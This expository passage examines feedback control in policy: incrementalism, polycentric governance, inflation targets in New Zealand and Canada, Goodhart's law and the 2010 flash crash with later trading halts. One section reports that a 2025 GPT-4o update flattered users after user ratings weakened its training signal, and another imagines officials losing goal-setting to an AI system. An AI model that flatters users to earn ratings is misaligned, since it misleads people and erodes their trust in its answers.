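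Lindblom's theory holds up in part. Most changes are small, and he never denied that a crisis could produce a large one, though he thought these rare. *Incrementalism and Public Policy-Making*, an overview of the research, names crises and mass public arousal as two occasions for major departures. But if much of the correction comes through large changes, years with only small ones are weak evidence that mutual adjustment is dealing with problems as they arise, because some problems may not have received attention yet.

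### Interests without a watchdog

The budget equations calculate a programme's funding as a percentage of the previous year's, so a programme for people whom no agency represents stays at zero until some special circumstance creates it. The economist Mancur Olson explained in 1965 why many interests lack a watchdog to create that circumstance. A few sugar producers each gain a great deal from a higher sugar price, so they pay for a lobby, while millions of consumers each lose only a few dollars, too little to make organising worth the trouble.

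Lindblom came to accept much of this. He had already conceded in 1959 that some interests lack a strong enough watchdog. By the late 1970s he thought business held a privileged position in market democracies, because governments need firms to invest and so anticipate what firms want before anyone lobbies. In the 1979 article he wrote that mutual adjustment works on ordinary questions but is weak or absent on the largest ones, such as the distribution of wealth and the powers of corporations. He argued in defence that central planners have the same blind spots and fewer people in a position to point them out. That is a reasonable answer to advocates of central planning, but it does little for people whom both arrangements leave out.

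### When small steps fail

Yehezkel Dror, an Israeli political scientist, objected in 1964 that Lindblom's method works only if present policies are mostly satisfactory and both the problems and the means of dealing with them change slowly. Otherwise the existing policy is a poor place to start.

Lustick (1980), in *Explaining the Variable Utility of Disjointed Incrementalism*, asked under what conditions small steps lose their value. He did not reject such steps, which many organisation theorists of the time recommended as the rational answer to a complicated world. Delayed effects are one such condition, because trial and error depends on errors being visible. Asbestos, for example, typically causes cancer decades after a worker has breathed it in. A factory that used slightly more each year would have seen no harm from any one increase, and by the time the first cases appeared, thousands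 of workers would have had a dangerous dose.

Thresholds are another problem. A lake can absorb fertiliser for years and stay clear, then turn green with algae within a season or two. A regulator who allows a little more fertiliser each year will take twenty increases without visible harm as evidence that the next one is safe. Reversing the last increase may not clear the lake either, since mud on the lake bed can keep releasing stored nutrients.

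Some goals also have no useful halfway point, as Paul Schulman argued in 1975 with the moon programme as his main example. Half the money for a moon landing would not buy a partial result that politicians could show to voters, so such a programme needs a large commitment at the start and tends to fail if support shrinks.

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described a dilemma. While a technology is new, people could change it easily but don't yet know what harm it will do. Once they know, whole industries depend on it and change has become slow and expensive. He recommended choosing technologies that people can correct cheaply, with small units, short construction times and little special infrastructure, rather than relying on better forecasts. American utilities did the opposite with nuclear power. In 1966 the Tennessee Valley Authority,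 a federal electricity company, ordered reactors of more than 1,000 megawatts, when the largest commercial reactors running in the country produced less than 300. Utilities had placed dozens of orders for large plants before anyone had operated one.

Joseph Morone and Edward Woodhouse reached a more encouraging view in *Averting Catastrophe* (1986), a study of how the United States had handled toxic chemicals, nuclear reactors, genetic engineering and damage to the atmosphere. They found that regulators had often avoided disaster by adding safeguards to trial and error. In the mid-1970s biologists paused some experiments that combined the genes of different species. The National Institutes of Health, which funded much of the research, then required strict containment, and relaxed the rules as results accumulated and the feared accidents did not happen. The first step erred on the side of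 caution, so a mistake would have delayed some research instead of killing people. This strategy works only if someone can hold a technology back until there is evidence, and if that evidence arrives reasonably soon.

According to Bendor's *Incrementalism* (2015), Lindblom's strategy has almost disappeared from scholarship as a package, but its separate elements thrive.

### Overlapping authorities and Ashby's law

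Lindblom defended having many decision-makers on the ground that they watch one another. Vincent and Elinor Ostrom of Indiana University used cybernetics to defend the same arrangement. Vincent had many long conversations with Ashby while at a research centre in Stanford in 1955–56. Lewis and Aligica's *The Ostroms on Self-Governance* traces the influence of these talks through the couple's later work, for which Elinor received the Nobel Prize in economics in 2009.

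The Ostroms favoured polycentric government, in which many decision-making bodies are formally independent of one another. A resident of an American suburb may live under a city, a county, a school district, a water district and a state, all with different boundaries. Reformers in the 1960s thought this was wasteful and wanted to merge the units. Vincent Ostrom replied with the law of requisite variety, arguing that a single authority with one set of rules has too few responses when conditions differ between places and services. Many authorities can try different rules, and officials and residents can see which work.

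Elinor Ostrom tested part of this in Indianapolis in the early 1970s. She compared small suburban police forces with the large city force in similar neighbourhoods, and the suburbs got equal or better service. She later collected cases from all over the world in which fishers, farmers and herders managed shared resources themselves. The rules differed markedly among the successful cases, as she would expect from Ashby's law.

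She stated the law in its stronger form, which leaves out buffering. A community with few boats may need hardly any rules if a large fish stock acts as a buffer. Having many authorities does not guarantee variety, since fifty districts that copy the same model statute have no more variety than a single district.

Lewis and Aligica trace a second idea to Ashby, about the rules for changing rules. Ashby described an automatic pilot wired the wrong way round, so that when the plane drifts, the autopilot pushes it further off course. The autopilot cannot fix this through its own loop, because the loop itself is faulty. The repair needs a second mechanism that acts on the first, and that mechanism may need another above it.

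The Ostroms described three levels of rules in society. Operational rules govern daily conduct, such as how many fish each boat may land. Collective-choice rules determine who sets the catch limit and how. Constitutional rules determine who may write the collective-choice rules. Suppose a limit per boat leads families to buy second boats, and the total catch rises. Stricter enforcement would only encourage them to buy more. The fishers can solve the problem if they have the right to meet and replace the limit per boat with a limit per family. Congress did something similar in 1974 when it changed its procedure for making budgets.

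Many independent authorities do badly when a problem affects all of them because, under Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam's trade-off, units that act separately have little variety at large scale. The Ostroms wanted larger units, nested above the small ones, to handle larger problems. That works if the larger unit exists before the problem does, but mutual adjustment among the small units may not create it in time.

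### Small steps in AI policy

California's rules for the most capable AI models came about through the kind of bargaining and small steps Lindblom described. In 2024 the legislature passed a bill that would have required developers of very large models to test them for catastrophic risks and be able to shut them down. Companies, researchers and members of Congress fought over it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A year later he signed a narrower law that mostly improves monitoring, by requiring large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state.

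Lustick's first condition, delayed effects, holds for some uses of AI and not for others. When a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, someone may notice within days and the company can change the model. If pupils who let a chatbot write their essays learn to write less well, the evidence will take years to collect, and by then the model will be long out of date. The *International AI Safety Report* (January 2025), by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and a large group of experts, describes an evidence dilemma in which early rules may prove unnecessary or useless, while waiting for proof may leave society unprepared. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will take decades to change the economy, because firms and institutions adapt slowly. If they are right, small steps have time to work. The short doubling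 times that testers report measure AI's capability and do not settle how fast its use will spread.

Thresholds are harder to judge because nobody knows where they lie. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2025) distinguishes a sudden catastrophe from an accumulative one, in which many moderate harms, such as manipulated news, weakened institutions and insecure infrastructure, erode a society until one more shock brings it down. A regulator who examined each harm separately could approve every one. Some companies and policy writers propose to name thresholds in advance and attach a duty to each. For example, if a model could substantially help an amateur make a biological weapon, its developer would have to add specific protections before release. The proposal suits dangers that a test can detect before the harm occurs, but not harms that accumulate across many products, because no single model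 crosses a threshold.

Collingridge's concern, whether people can undo a mistake, depends less on what a model can do than on how a company releases it. A company that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw it within hours. Once a company has published the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, anyone may keep a copy, and no later rule can recall them all. A government therefore cannot undo the effects of allowing publication, even though this may look like one small permission among others. Morone and Woodhouse would advise starting with restricted release and relaxing the restriction as evidence comes in. Competitors who publish sooner make that strategy harder to maintain, and restricted release also prevents outside researchers from running some of the tests that would supply the evidence.

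Watchdogs also vary in strength. In 2023, American screenwriters went on strike for almost five months and won a contract that limits how studios may use AI-written material. They had a union, a strike fund and a few large employers to bargain with. A job applicant rejected by a screening program usually has none of these and may never learn that a program was involved.

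## Inflation targets and the question of who sets the goal

The people who set the American federal budget used the previous year's sum as their reference value, and nobody wrote down where spending should end up. Central banks do write down their goal, which for many is inflation of two per cent a year. This makes monetary policy one of the clearest feedback loops in public life. Statisticians measure prices every month, and the bank compares the result with its target. It raises interest rates when inflation is too high and lowers them when it is too low. Higher rates make loans more expensive, so households and firms spend less and sellers find it harder to raise prices.

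### A rule for interest rates

In 1993 the American economist John Taylor showed that a short formula came close to the interest rates that the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, had set since 1987:

i = π + 0.5(π − 2) + 0.5y + 2

Here i is the bank's interest rate, π is inflation over the past year, and y is the percentage by which the economy's output exceeds what it can sustain. The 2 in the bracket is the inflation target, which Taylor had to assume because the Federal Reserve did not announce one until 2012. The final 2 is his estimate of the interest rate, minus inflation, in an economy that needs neither stimulus nor restraint.

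Lord (2026) reports in *Bank of Canada keeps 2% inflation target in mandate renewal* that Canadian inflation reached 3.1 per cent in September 2026, and that the Bank of Canada raised its rate to 2.5 per cent in October. If output was at its sustainable level, the formula gives a rate of 3.1 + 0.55 + 0 + 2 = 5.65 per cent. The difference doesn't show that the Bank made a mistake, because many economists now put the last term well below 2, and an economy with idle workers needs a lower rate. No major central bank sets its rate by formula alone, and central banks often tolerate a price rise that they expect to pass, such as one caused by a war.

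The formula's gain, the 1.5 points it adds to the interest rate for each extra point of inflation, matters more than its exact result. If the gain were only 0.5 and inflation rose from 2 to 4 per cent, the bank would raise its rate from 4 to 5 per cent, but the cost of borrowing after inflation would fall from 2 to 1 per cent. People would borrow more and push prices up further, so the loop would amplify the deviation it was meant to correct. With a gain of 1.5, the rate would rise to 7 per cent and the cost of borrowing after inflation to 3 per cent.

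Interest rates affect prices only after a long and variable delay, so a central bank depends heavily on its forecasts, as Christainsen notes in *The Role of Forecasting in Meeting Inflation Targets*. In Deutsch's terms, forecasts give the bank the lead it needs to make up for lag.

### How New Zealand arrived at its number

New Zealand's inflation ran at around 10 to 15 per cent for most of the 1970s and early 1980s. The finance minister controlled the Reserve Bank, the country's central bank. According to Don Brash, the bank's governor from 1988 to 2002, the minister received confidential warnings throughout 1981 that inflation was building and did nothing because he faced an election (*Practical Experiences in Reducing Inflation*, 2008).

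The Labour government that took office in New Zealand in 1984 told the Reserve Bank to bring inflation down but set no numerical target. Silverstone (2014), in *Inflation Targeting in New Zealand*, describes his March 1987 survey of the Bank's 25 or so economists, which asked whether the Bank should have an explicit path for inflation, even if only for internal use. About half replied, seven in favour and five against.

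New Zealand's inflation target of 0 to 2 per cent came from a television interview on 1 April 1988. Inflation had just fallen below 10 per cent, and the finance minister, Roger Douglas, worried that people would expect the Reserve Bank to relax and settle for 5 to 7 per cent. He said he was thinking of "around 0, or 0 to 1%". The Bank's economists assumed that the price index overstated inflation by about one point, so they treated a measured rate of 1 per cent as stable prices and allowed a point either way. Marginal Revolution's *How New Zealand invented inflation targeting* (2025) quotes Michael Reddell, the head of the Bank's monetary policy unit, as saying that they settled on the range "more by osmosis than by ministerial sign-off".

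The participants' memories differ. Douglas told The Japan Times (2023) that he "just announced it was gonna be 2%, and it sort of stuck", and Silverstone also dates the range of 0 to 2 to the April announcement. Brash's version is more detailed, and *Legislating for independence*, in Te Ara, the country's official encyclopedia, supports his account that Douglas spoke of no more than 1 per cent. Douglas is probably remembering two steps as one. The deadline was chosen just as casually. Brash proposed early 1993, and Douglas asked whether the end of 1992 was feasible because he liked the sound of "0 to 2 by '92".

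Parliament wrote the arrangement into law in 1989, making stable prices the Bank's only monetary policy objective. The minister and the governor set the inflation target in a public agreement, and the governor could lose his job for missing it. A central banker's speech published by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS, 2000) attributes this design more to the Harvard Business School than to Chicago's monetarist economists. At the time, the government was giving all its agencies clear objectives and managers who answered for results.

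The first agreement, which the New Zealand Gazette's *Education and Finance Notices* (1990) printed that March, contains detailed rules for changing the target. The government could suspend the target by formal order, and the two sides then had 30 days to agree a new one. A large change in sales tax or import prices, or a natural disaster, would also lead to renegotiation, but wage rises and higher profit margins would not.

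That last exclusion committed the Bank to respond to high wage claims as the Bundesbank had in the 1970s, by restricting demand, which reduced employment. In late 1990 Ken Douglas, the head of New Zealand's trade union federation, wrote that the Bank's objective was too narrow, but that unions had to moderate their claims while it remained in place. He then campaigned for moderate settlements. West Germany's Concerted Action had tried to coordinate wages with published figures that bound nobody, whereas New Zealand's central bank was committed to meeting its target.

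Inflation fell below 2 per cent by the end of 1991, sooner than planned. Reducing it contributed to a rise in unemployment to about 11 per cent, as did the government's other reforms and a weak world economy.

### Who may change the number

New Zealand has changed its inflation target range several times. *Inflation Targeting in New Zealand* (McDermott and Williams, 2018) lists a widening to 0–3 per cent in 1996, at the wish of a new coalition government, and a move to 1–3 per cent in 2002. Before the 2002 change, politicians and business groups had complained that the target was too low and held back growth. The Reserve Bank found no clear evidence that 2 per cent was better or worse for growth than 1.5 per cent, so the choice had to be made on other grounds. The public's long-run expectations of inflation rose as soon as the range did.

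By 2014 more than 25 countries had adopted inflation targets, and most rich countries had settled at or near 2 per cent. Economists came to defend the number with arguments that had played little part in that television interview. For example, a margin above zero protects against falling prices and gives the central bank more room to cut interest rates in a slump. Who chooses the number varies from place to place.

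| Country or area | Start of the target | Who chose the number |
|---|---|---|
| New Zealand | 1990 | Finance minister and governor, in a public agreement |
| Canada | 1991 | Government and central bank jointly |
| Britain | 1992 | Government |
| Euro area | 1998 | The European Central Bank, under a treaty that requires price stability but gives no figure |
| United States | 2012 | The Federal Reserve's own committee, under a law that gives no figure |

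Canada has the most regular procedure for reconsidering its inflation target, which the government and the Bank of Canada review every five years. But in February 2025, as the latest review opened, Governor Tiff Macklem said that "now is not the time to question the anchor". According to BNN Bloomberg (2025), this was the first time since 1995 that the Bank had ruled out reconsidering the target before a review, and it had at least floated alternatives in earlier ones. Its researchers instead studied supply shocks, housing costs and measures of underlying inflation.

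The Bank then consulted the public. CP24's *Public support is strong for 2% inflation target, Bank of Canada says* (2026) reports broad support for the target, but also that many Canadians felt the consumer price index did not reflect their own shopping bills and trusted the Bank less as a result. They also wanted interest rates to change gradually. In November 2026 the Bank and the federal government renewed the target for January 2027 to December 2031, according to the Bank of Canada's *Renewing Canada’s monetary policy framework*.

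Macklem refused because people plan around an inflation target, so the target itself affects wages and prices. A thermostat's setting, by contrast, doesn't affect the room until the heater starts. Canadian inflation peaked at 8.1 per cent in 2022, and Macklem credits the target with keeping long-term expectations steady. New Zealand's experience in 2002 also suggests that people notice when the target changes. But the same argument can be made at every review, and it grows stronger the longer the target has stood. If it is never safe to question the target, people can't change it in practice.

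### Where goals come from

Deutsch would have counted the Canadian review as feedback that can change the goal, but he would have asked whether anyone could have gotten a different target considered.

Geoffrey Vickers, an English lawyer who had served on the board of the nationalised coal industry, doubted that goals are the right place to start. In *The Art of Judgment* (1965) he wrote that people who run institutions keep many relations within acceptable limits at once, such as a hospital's relation to its patients, staff and budget. They judge what the situation is and how much it matters, and each judgement can alter the other. The standards shift as people apply them. New Zealanders lived with inflation above ten per cent for years, but in 1995 a rate of 2.2 per cent was a breach that the Bank had to explain. On this view, the Canadians who distrusted the price index were helping to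 set the standard, because they were arguing about what deserved measuring.

The American engineer William Powers placed the reference value inside each living thing. In *Behavior: The Control of Perception* (1973) he argued that people act to keep what they perceive close to a state they prefer. He demonstrated this with two rubber bands knotted together. One person holds one end and tries to keep the knot over a mark on the table, while a second person pulls the other end about. The first person's hand mirrors the second's so exactly that an onlooker who doesn't know about the mark may think the second person controls the first's hand. For Powers, higher loops set the references of lower ones, and evolution and learning shape the highest. A government can therefore disturb what people care about but cannot simply install a goal in them. Ken Douglas wanted to save jobs, and the Bank's target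 changed how he tried to do that without becoming his own goal.

Critics of all three accounts reply that a feedback model can describe how a goal is pursued but cannot justify the goal. A thermostat works equally well at 20 °C and at 35 °C. Ulrich raised this objection against Beer, and it is correct. Powers explains why people have the references they have, but that doesn't make the references good. Deutsch's ranking of purposes is itself a value judgement, and Vickers gives no test of whether a revised standard improves on the old one. In their joint statement, the Bank of Canada (2026) and the government justify low inflation by appealing to Canadians' economic and financial well-being, a goal that comes from outside the feedback loop.

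The feedback loop can still provide evidence about the side effects of pursuing a goal. New Zealand's Reserve Bank learned by trying that it could probably hold inflation within a two-percentage-point range only by making output and employment vary more than it thought acceptable. That evidence didn't determine how much variation was acceptable.

### A value that nobody chose

So far someone has always chosen the target. The sociologist Kent McClelland, who built on Powers's work, simulated what happens when many people control the same variable but want different values for it. The simplest case can be worked out with a little algebra.

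Call the variable x. Actor i wants it to be r_i and pushes in proportion to the gap, with gain g_i, so the push is g_i(r_i − x). The variable is the sum of the outside disturbance d and all the pushes:

x = d + Σ g_i(r_i − x)

Moving the terms that contain x to the left gives x(1 + Σ g_i) = d + Σ g_i r_i, and therefore

x = (d + Σ g_i r_i) / (1 + Σ g_i)

Suppose a hundred people share a hall and want it at 20 °C, while an automated system tries to keep it at 30 °C. Let x be the number of degrees above 20. Each person has a gain of 1 and a goal of 0, and the automated system has a gain of 100 and a goal of 10. With no disturbance, x settles at 1,000 / 201, or about 4.98, so the hall stays near 25 °C, which matches neither goal.

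The formula weights each actor by gain, so the single automated actor counts for as much as all the people together, even though 20 °C would win a vote by a hundred to one. Each person also keeps pushing with a force of about 5 all day to hold a temperature they dislike.

The hall's temperature is very stable. A cold draught that would lower it by 20 degrees on its own lowers it by 20/201 of a degree, or about a tenth. An observer who tested the hall with draughts would conclude that something was holding it at 25 °C. In *Powers of Perceptual Control*, Martin Taylor uses this kind of collective control to explain why a community's customs stay stable and newcomers adapt to them. But *Social Control* (2021), a chapter of a guide to research on living control systems, says that conflict can make a variable appear to be under control when it isn't.

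Both can be right, depending on how much strength the actors have in reserve. Suppose each person can push with a force of at most 2 and the automated system with at most 205. If they all push as hard as they can, the hall stays at 25 °C, because 205 − 200 = 5. But none of them has any strength left to respond, so a draught of one degree cools the hall by a full degree.

The formula also ignores time. It gives the temperature at which the hall settles if all the actors adjust gradually. If everyone responded at full strength to a reading one step old, the temperature would swing further at each step until the hall was uninhabitable or the equipment reached its limits. If the automated system starts first, it holds the hall at almost 30 °C until the people begin to respond.

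Goals can change as well, which may be the most important limit for politics, because the side that never adapts decides the outcome even if it gets no stronger. Suppose people come to accept whatever temperature they have lived with for a while, and the automated system's goal stays fixed. Once the people accept 25 °C, the hall settles at about 27.5 °C. They get used to that too, and the process ends at 29.9 °C, the temperature the system would have produced alone. By then the people have stopped pushing and have no complaint.

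Under the stricter test, which counts something as a goal only if there is evidence of it apart from the outcome, 25 °C is nobody's goal and nobody controls it. The hall's occupants can regain control by meeting and deciding what the automated system may do, which means changing its gain or setting instead of trying harder to counteract it.

### When a measure becomes a target

Someone who has chosen a goal also needs a way to measure it. In the 1970s many central banks tried to control inflation through the quantity of money, because the two had moved together. Banks and their customers responded by moving money into accounts that the target did not cover, and the relationship weakened. In 1975 Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, generalised this into Goodhart's law, which holds that a statistical regularity tends to break down once someone uses it for control. Silverstone's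 1987 research proposal for the Reserve Bank lists targeting, along with changes in the financial sector, among the reasons many countries had stopped relying on a single indicator.

A price index is harder to manipulate, since no firm gains much by shifting the average of hundreds of prices. But New Zealand's index in 1990 included the cost of mortgages, so raising interest rates to reduce inflation at first increased the measured rate. The first agreement therefore required the Reserve Bank to publish a second index without this flaw and to let outsiders verify it. In Argentina, which lacked such checks, the government interfered with the statistics office from 2007, and for years the official inflation rate was far below private estimates.

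AI developers face the same problem in training. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, that flattered users and praised poor ideas. The company withdrew it within days. It said that adding users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to its training signals had weakened the signal that held flattery in check. Such ratings are a fair indication of a good answer, but they become less reliable once a model is trained to earn them.

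### Who sets the goals of AI systems

Developers have begun to publish how they want their models to behave. OpenAI issued its Model Spec in 2024 and revised it several times in 2025. The spec puts the company's own rules ahead of instructions from businesses that build on the model, and those ahead of instructions from users. Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. In it, Anthropic asks Claude, for now, to put not undermining people's ability to oversee and correct AI above its other values. This resembles the top of Deutsch's ranking, where keeping the ability to change a goal matters more than the goal.

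These documents make the intended goals public, which is a gain, but a company can rewrite them at any time without anyone else's consent. In August 2025 OpenAI reported on a survey of about a thousand people around the world on how its models should respond to difficult requests. Their views mostly agreed with the Model Spec. Where they did not, the company changed some passages and declined to change others. Like OpenAI, Canada's central bank decided which questions to put to the public, but a finance minister whom voters can remove had to sign the result, and no comparable person signs a model specification.

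A thermostat can be set directly to 20 °C, but developers have to train a model on examples and ratings until its behaviour comes close to its specification, and they can find out how close only by testing it. Nobody can read a model's operating goals from its millions or billions of parameters as confidently as the minister and the governor could read "0 to 2 per cent" and check it against the index.

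Organisations can also lose control of their goals by asking AI to propose them. Chin and colleagues treat the inability to set or reset goals as a separate way of losing control. The inability can be complete, as when a group can no longer come together to choose goals, or partial, as when an organisation can no longer set them in one field. It can also mean keeping a goal that is no longer useful.

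Suppose a city's education department asks an AI system each year to draft targets for its schools. Because the system works from existing data, its drafts favour attendance and test scores over things that nobody records. Busy officials approve almost everything. After a few years they judge each new draft against last year's targets, which the system also wrote, much as Congress judged a budget request against last year's grant. The officials, like the people in the hall, have adapted while the system has not. Vickers would add that people form standards by judging cases, so officials who rarely judge will have fewer standards to apply when a draft is bad.

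People can own a goal they did not invent. Reserve Bank staff turned Douglas's remark into a range of 0 to 2 percent, and ministers have long relied on experts to draft their aims. The minister could ask the staff why they had added a point, and politicians later widened the range without objection from the Bank. An education department could keep a similar ability to question and change its targets if its officials wrote down their own before seeing the AI system's, and if head teachers and parents could put a rival target on the agenda.

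## The stock-market crash of 6 May 2010 and automatic trading halts

Prices on an electronic exchange can move too fast for people to respond, whereas consumer prices move slowly enough for a central bank to take weeks over a decision. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and recovered most of the loss within about half an hour. The fall began in the futures market, where it ended when software paused trading for five seconds under conditions the exchange had set in advance.

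### Thirty-six minutes

The market was the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 index of 500 large American companies. Traders use it to bet on the stock market or to insure against a fall. The staffs of the federal regulators for shares, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and for futures, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), reconstructed the day in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). Prices had been volatile since the morning because of bad economic news from Europe, and buyers were becoming scarce. At 2:32 p.m. New York time, a mutual fund company started a computer program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to insure shares it held. The regulators did not name the company, but according to PLANSPONSOR's *Regulators Release Flash Crash Probe Report* (2010), a source told the Associated Press that it was Waddell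 & Reed.

The program aimed to sell 9 per cent of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time. This rule makes sense when heavy trading means that many people want to buy, which was not the case on 6 May. High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought the contracts and quickly resold them, largely to one another. In the last 14 seconds before the pause they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. The reselling counted as volume, so the program sold faster. *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (2010) identifies this as an amplifying loop.

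A simplified calculation shows when such a loop gets out of hand. Let B be the volume per minute that has nothing to do with the program, and suppose each contract the program sells changes hands *k* times in the following minute. Then

next minute's volume = B + 0.09 × *k* × this minute's volume

If *k* is 5, the multiplier is 0.45 and volume settles at about 1.8 times B. If *k* is 12, the multiplier is 1.08 and volume keeps growing until the program has nothing left to sell. The switch between the two outcomes comes at a *k* of about 11. The fund company could not know *k*, because *k* depended on other firms' software.

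By 2:45 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts, and the E-mini had lost more than 5 per cent in under five minutes. At 2:45:28 buy orders totalled fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1 per cent of the number at the start of the day. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME), which runs the E-mini market, then paused trading automatically. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues explain this safeguard in *The Flash Crash* (2017), the main academic study. The safeguard is designed for stop orders, which become sales when the price falls to a set level and can therefore trigger one another. If executing them would move the price by more than six index points, about half a per cent, the software stops all trades. That day's pause lasted five seconds, during which traders could enter, change or cancel orders. An auction then set a single price at which trading reopened.

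Trading resumed at 2:45:33, and prices steadied and soon began to rise. By 3:08 the E-mini was almost back to its level before the fall. The pause gave buyers a chance to return, but it did not remove the disturbance, because the fund's program kept running until about 2:51 and sold its remaining contracts while prices rose. One episode is not enough to show that buyers would have stayed away without the pause.

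Share trading did not pause on all venues at once. According to CME Group, the New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in Procter & Gamble, 3M and Accenture, while orders went to other venues that had fewer buyers. Accenture traded at one cent at 2:47:54, more than two minutes after the futures had begun to recover. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60 per cent away from their 2:40 prices. The exchanges later cancelled these trades. At its lowest point, the Dow Jones index of 30 large companies was down nearly 1,000 points, or about 9 per cent.

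### The dispute over causes

Kirilenko and colleagues had the CFTC's records of every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May, covering more than 15,000 accounts. They classified 16 as high-frequency traders, which made up about a third of trading volume on the three days before the crash. These 16 accounts together never held more than about 4,000 contracts. Some 190 slower market makers also bought and sold all day without building up large holdings. The two groups' combined holdings stayed below 6,000 contracts, so they could not have absorbed an order for 75,000.

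The study measured, second by second, how each group's holdings moved with the price. This pattern changed during the crash for the slower market makers, but it did not change significantly for the high-frequency traders while prices fell. On ordinary days too, the high-frequency traders bought just before prices rose and sold just before they fell. They made 58 per cent of the purchases that used up the last contracts on offer at a price before it rose, compared with 34 per cent of all purchases made by accepting an existing offer. Shortly before the pause on 6 May, they sold about 2,000 contracts as prices dropped further.

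Kirilenko and colleagues put more blame on high-frequency traders in earlier drafts. Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues (2011) concluded that these traders had not triggered the crash but had made it worse. In a 2014 draft, Kirilenko and colleagues wrote that the traders had contributed to the crash by demanding immediate trades ahead of others. Both conclusions are compatible with the final version, because trading habits that do little harm on a quiet day can deepen a crash when buyers are scarce, even if no trader changes behavior.

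Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara found signs of abnormal order flow hours before the fall. Menkveld and Yueshen argued that the usual link between the E-mini and a large fund that tracks the same index had broken down. The data company Nanex claimed that the fund company's program only posted offers and waited for buyers, so it could not have pushed the price down. But in Menkveld and Yueshen's records, half of the program's orders were for immediate sale. In 2015 American prosecutors charged a British trader, Navinder Sarao, who had placed large sell orders that he meant to cancel. He pleaded guilty, but he had switched off his program about five minutes before the pause, so his role in the steepest part of the fall is doubtful.

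CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) concluded in *Crash Cart* that there was "no one culprit", which fits the evidence best. The sale was probably the trigger, but its size alone does not explain the crash. The same company had earlier sold as many contracts in a day, over more than five hours, without causing a crash.

### From halts to price bands

The United States already had a circuit breaker for the whole stock market. Connault recounts in *Price Discovery During Market Wide Circuit Breakers* that the exchanges introduced it after 19 October 1987, when the Dow lost 22.6 per cent in a day. In 2010 only a fall of at least 10 per cent would trigger it, so it did not operate on 6 May.

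The SEC and the exchanges therefore added trading halts for single shares. Under the rule reprinted in Misunderstood Finance's *SEC CFTC Issues Report on May 6 2010* (2010), trading in a share stopped for five minutes on every American market if its price changed by 10 per cent within five minutes. The SEC approved the rule for the S&P 500 companies on 10 June, five weeks after the crash, and for about a thousand companies and some funds in September. A halt began only after a trade at a bad price, so one mistyped order could stop trading in a share.

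The SEC's *New Measures to Address Market Volatility* describes the replacement, approved in May 2012, which prevents such trades. Software calculates a band around the average price of the past five minutes, usually 5 per cent either way for large companies and 10 per cent for others, and nobody can trade outside it. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes. The market-wide halt now depends on the S&P 500. A fall of 7 or 13 per cent from the previous day's close stops trading for 15 minutes, and a fall of 20 per cent closes the market for the day.

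The bands were tested most severely on 24 August 2015, after sharp falls in share prices abroad. The SEC's *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015* (2015) records that E-mini futures were down 5 per cent, their overnight limit, before the stock market opened. Many New York shares then opened late. This disrupted exchange-traded funds, which hold baskets of shares and trade like a single share, because the traders who normally keep a fund's price close to the value of its basket could not tell what the basket was worth. According to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*, there were 1,278 halts that day, of which 1,058 were in 327 exchange-traded products. About 80 per cent of such products had no halts.

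The reference value was part of the trouble. If a fund had no trade in its opening auction, the software centred the price band on the midpoint between the highest bid and the lowest offer. Suppose a fund's shares are worth $98, but the only bid is $60 and the lowest offer is $100. The midpoint is $80, and the wider 10 per cent band used at the opening allows trades only between $72 and $88, so the rule keeps the fund from returning to its proper price. In InvestmentNews' *ETF scrutiny continues after chaos of Aug. 24*, a market participant complained that the five-minute halts were also too short for the underlying shares to settle, so some funds resumed trading and promptly halted again.

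It is less clear how much the halts added to the disorder. Gerig and Murphy's *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015* traced the pauses to a surge in trading and the withdrawal of buyers and sellers who normally stand ready to trade. A consultant's study for the SEC found that trading conditions worsened about as much around halts as in other large price moves. Conditions might have worsened anyway, or traders might have withdrawn because they expected a halt. The effect of the faulty midpoint is easier to judge, since most halts occurred in securities without an opening trade. The exchanges corrected the midpoint in July 2016, almost eleven months later.

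The market-wide halt took effect four times in March 2020, as the coronavirus spread, and only once before that, in 1997, according to the MWCB Working Group's *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021).

| Date | Trading stopped at | Change in the S&P 500 that day |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12% |
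| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | −5.2% |

The working group concluded that the halts had worked as intended and appeared to have calmed the market without doing harm. The group was judging its own members' rules, since it consisted of the exchanges and the brokers' self-regulatory body, with advisers from trading firms. The World Federation of Exchanges, another industry body, also found that returns stabilised on average after the halts, according to Markets Media's *Circuit Breakers Effective for Managing Volatility* (2022). But extreme movements often subside by themselves, and nobody can observe how the market would have behaved on those four days without halts. On three of the four days the index closed below the level that had stopped trading. This does not mean the halts failed, because they are meant to prevent disorderly falls, not falls that reflect bad news.

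China had a worse experience with halts. In January 2016 it introduced a rule that stopped trading for 15 minutes when the market fell 5 per cent and closed it for the day at 7 per cent. On 7 January the first halt came within minutes of the opening. Because the second threshold was so close, the halt gave people a reason to sell before they were locked in, and the market closed almost as soon as trading resumed. The regulator suspended the rule that evening, in its first week.

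### A brake set in advance

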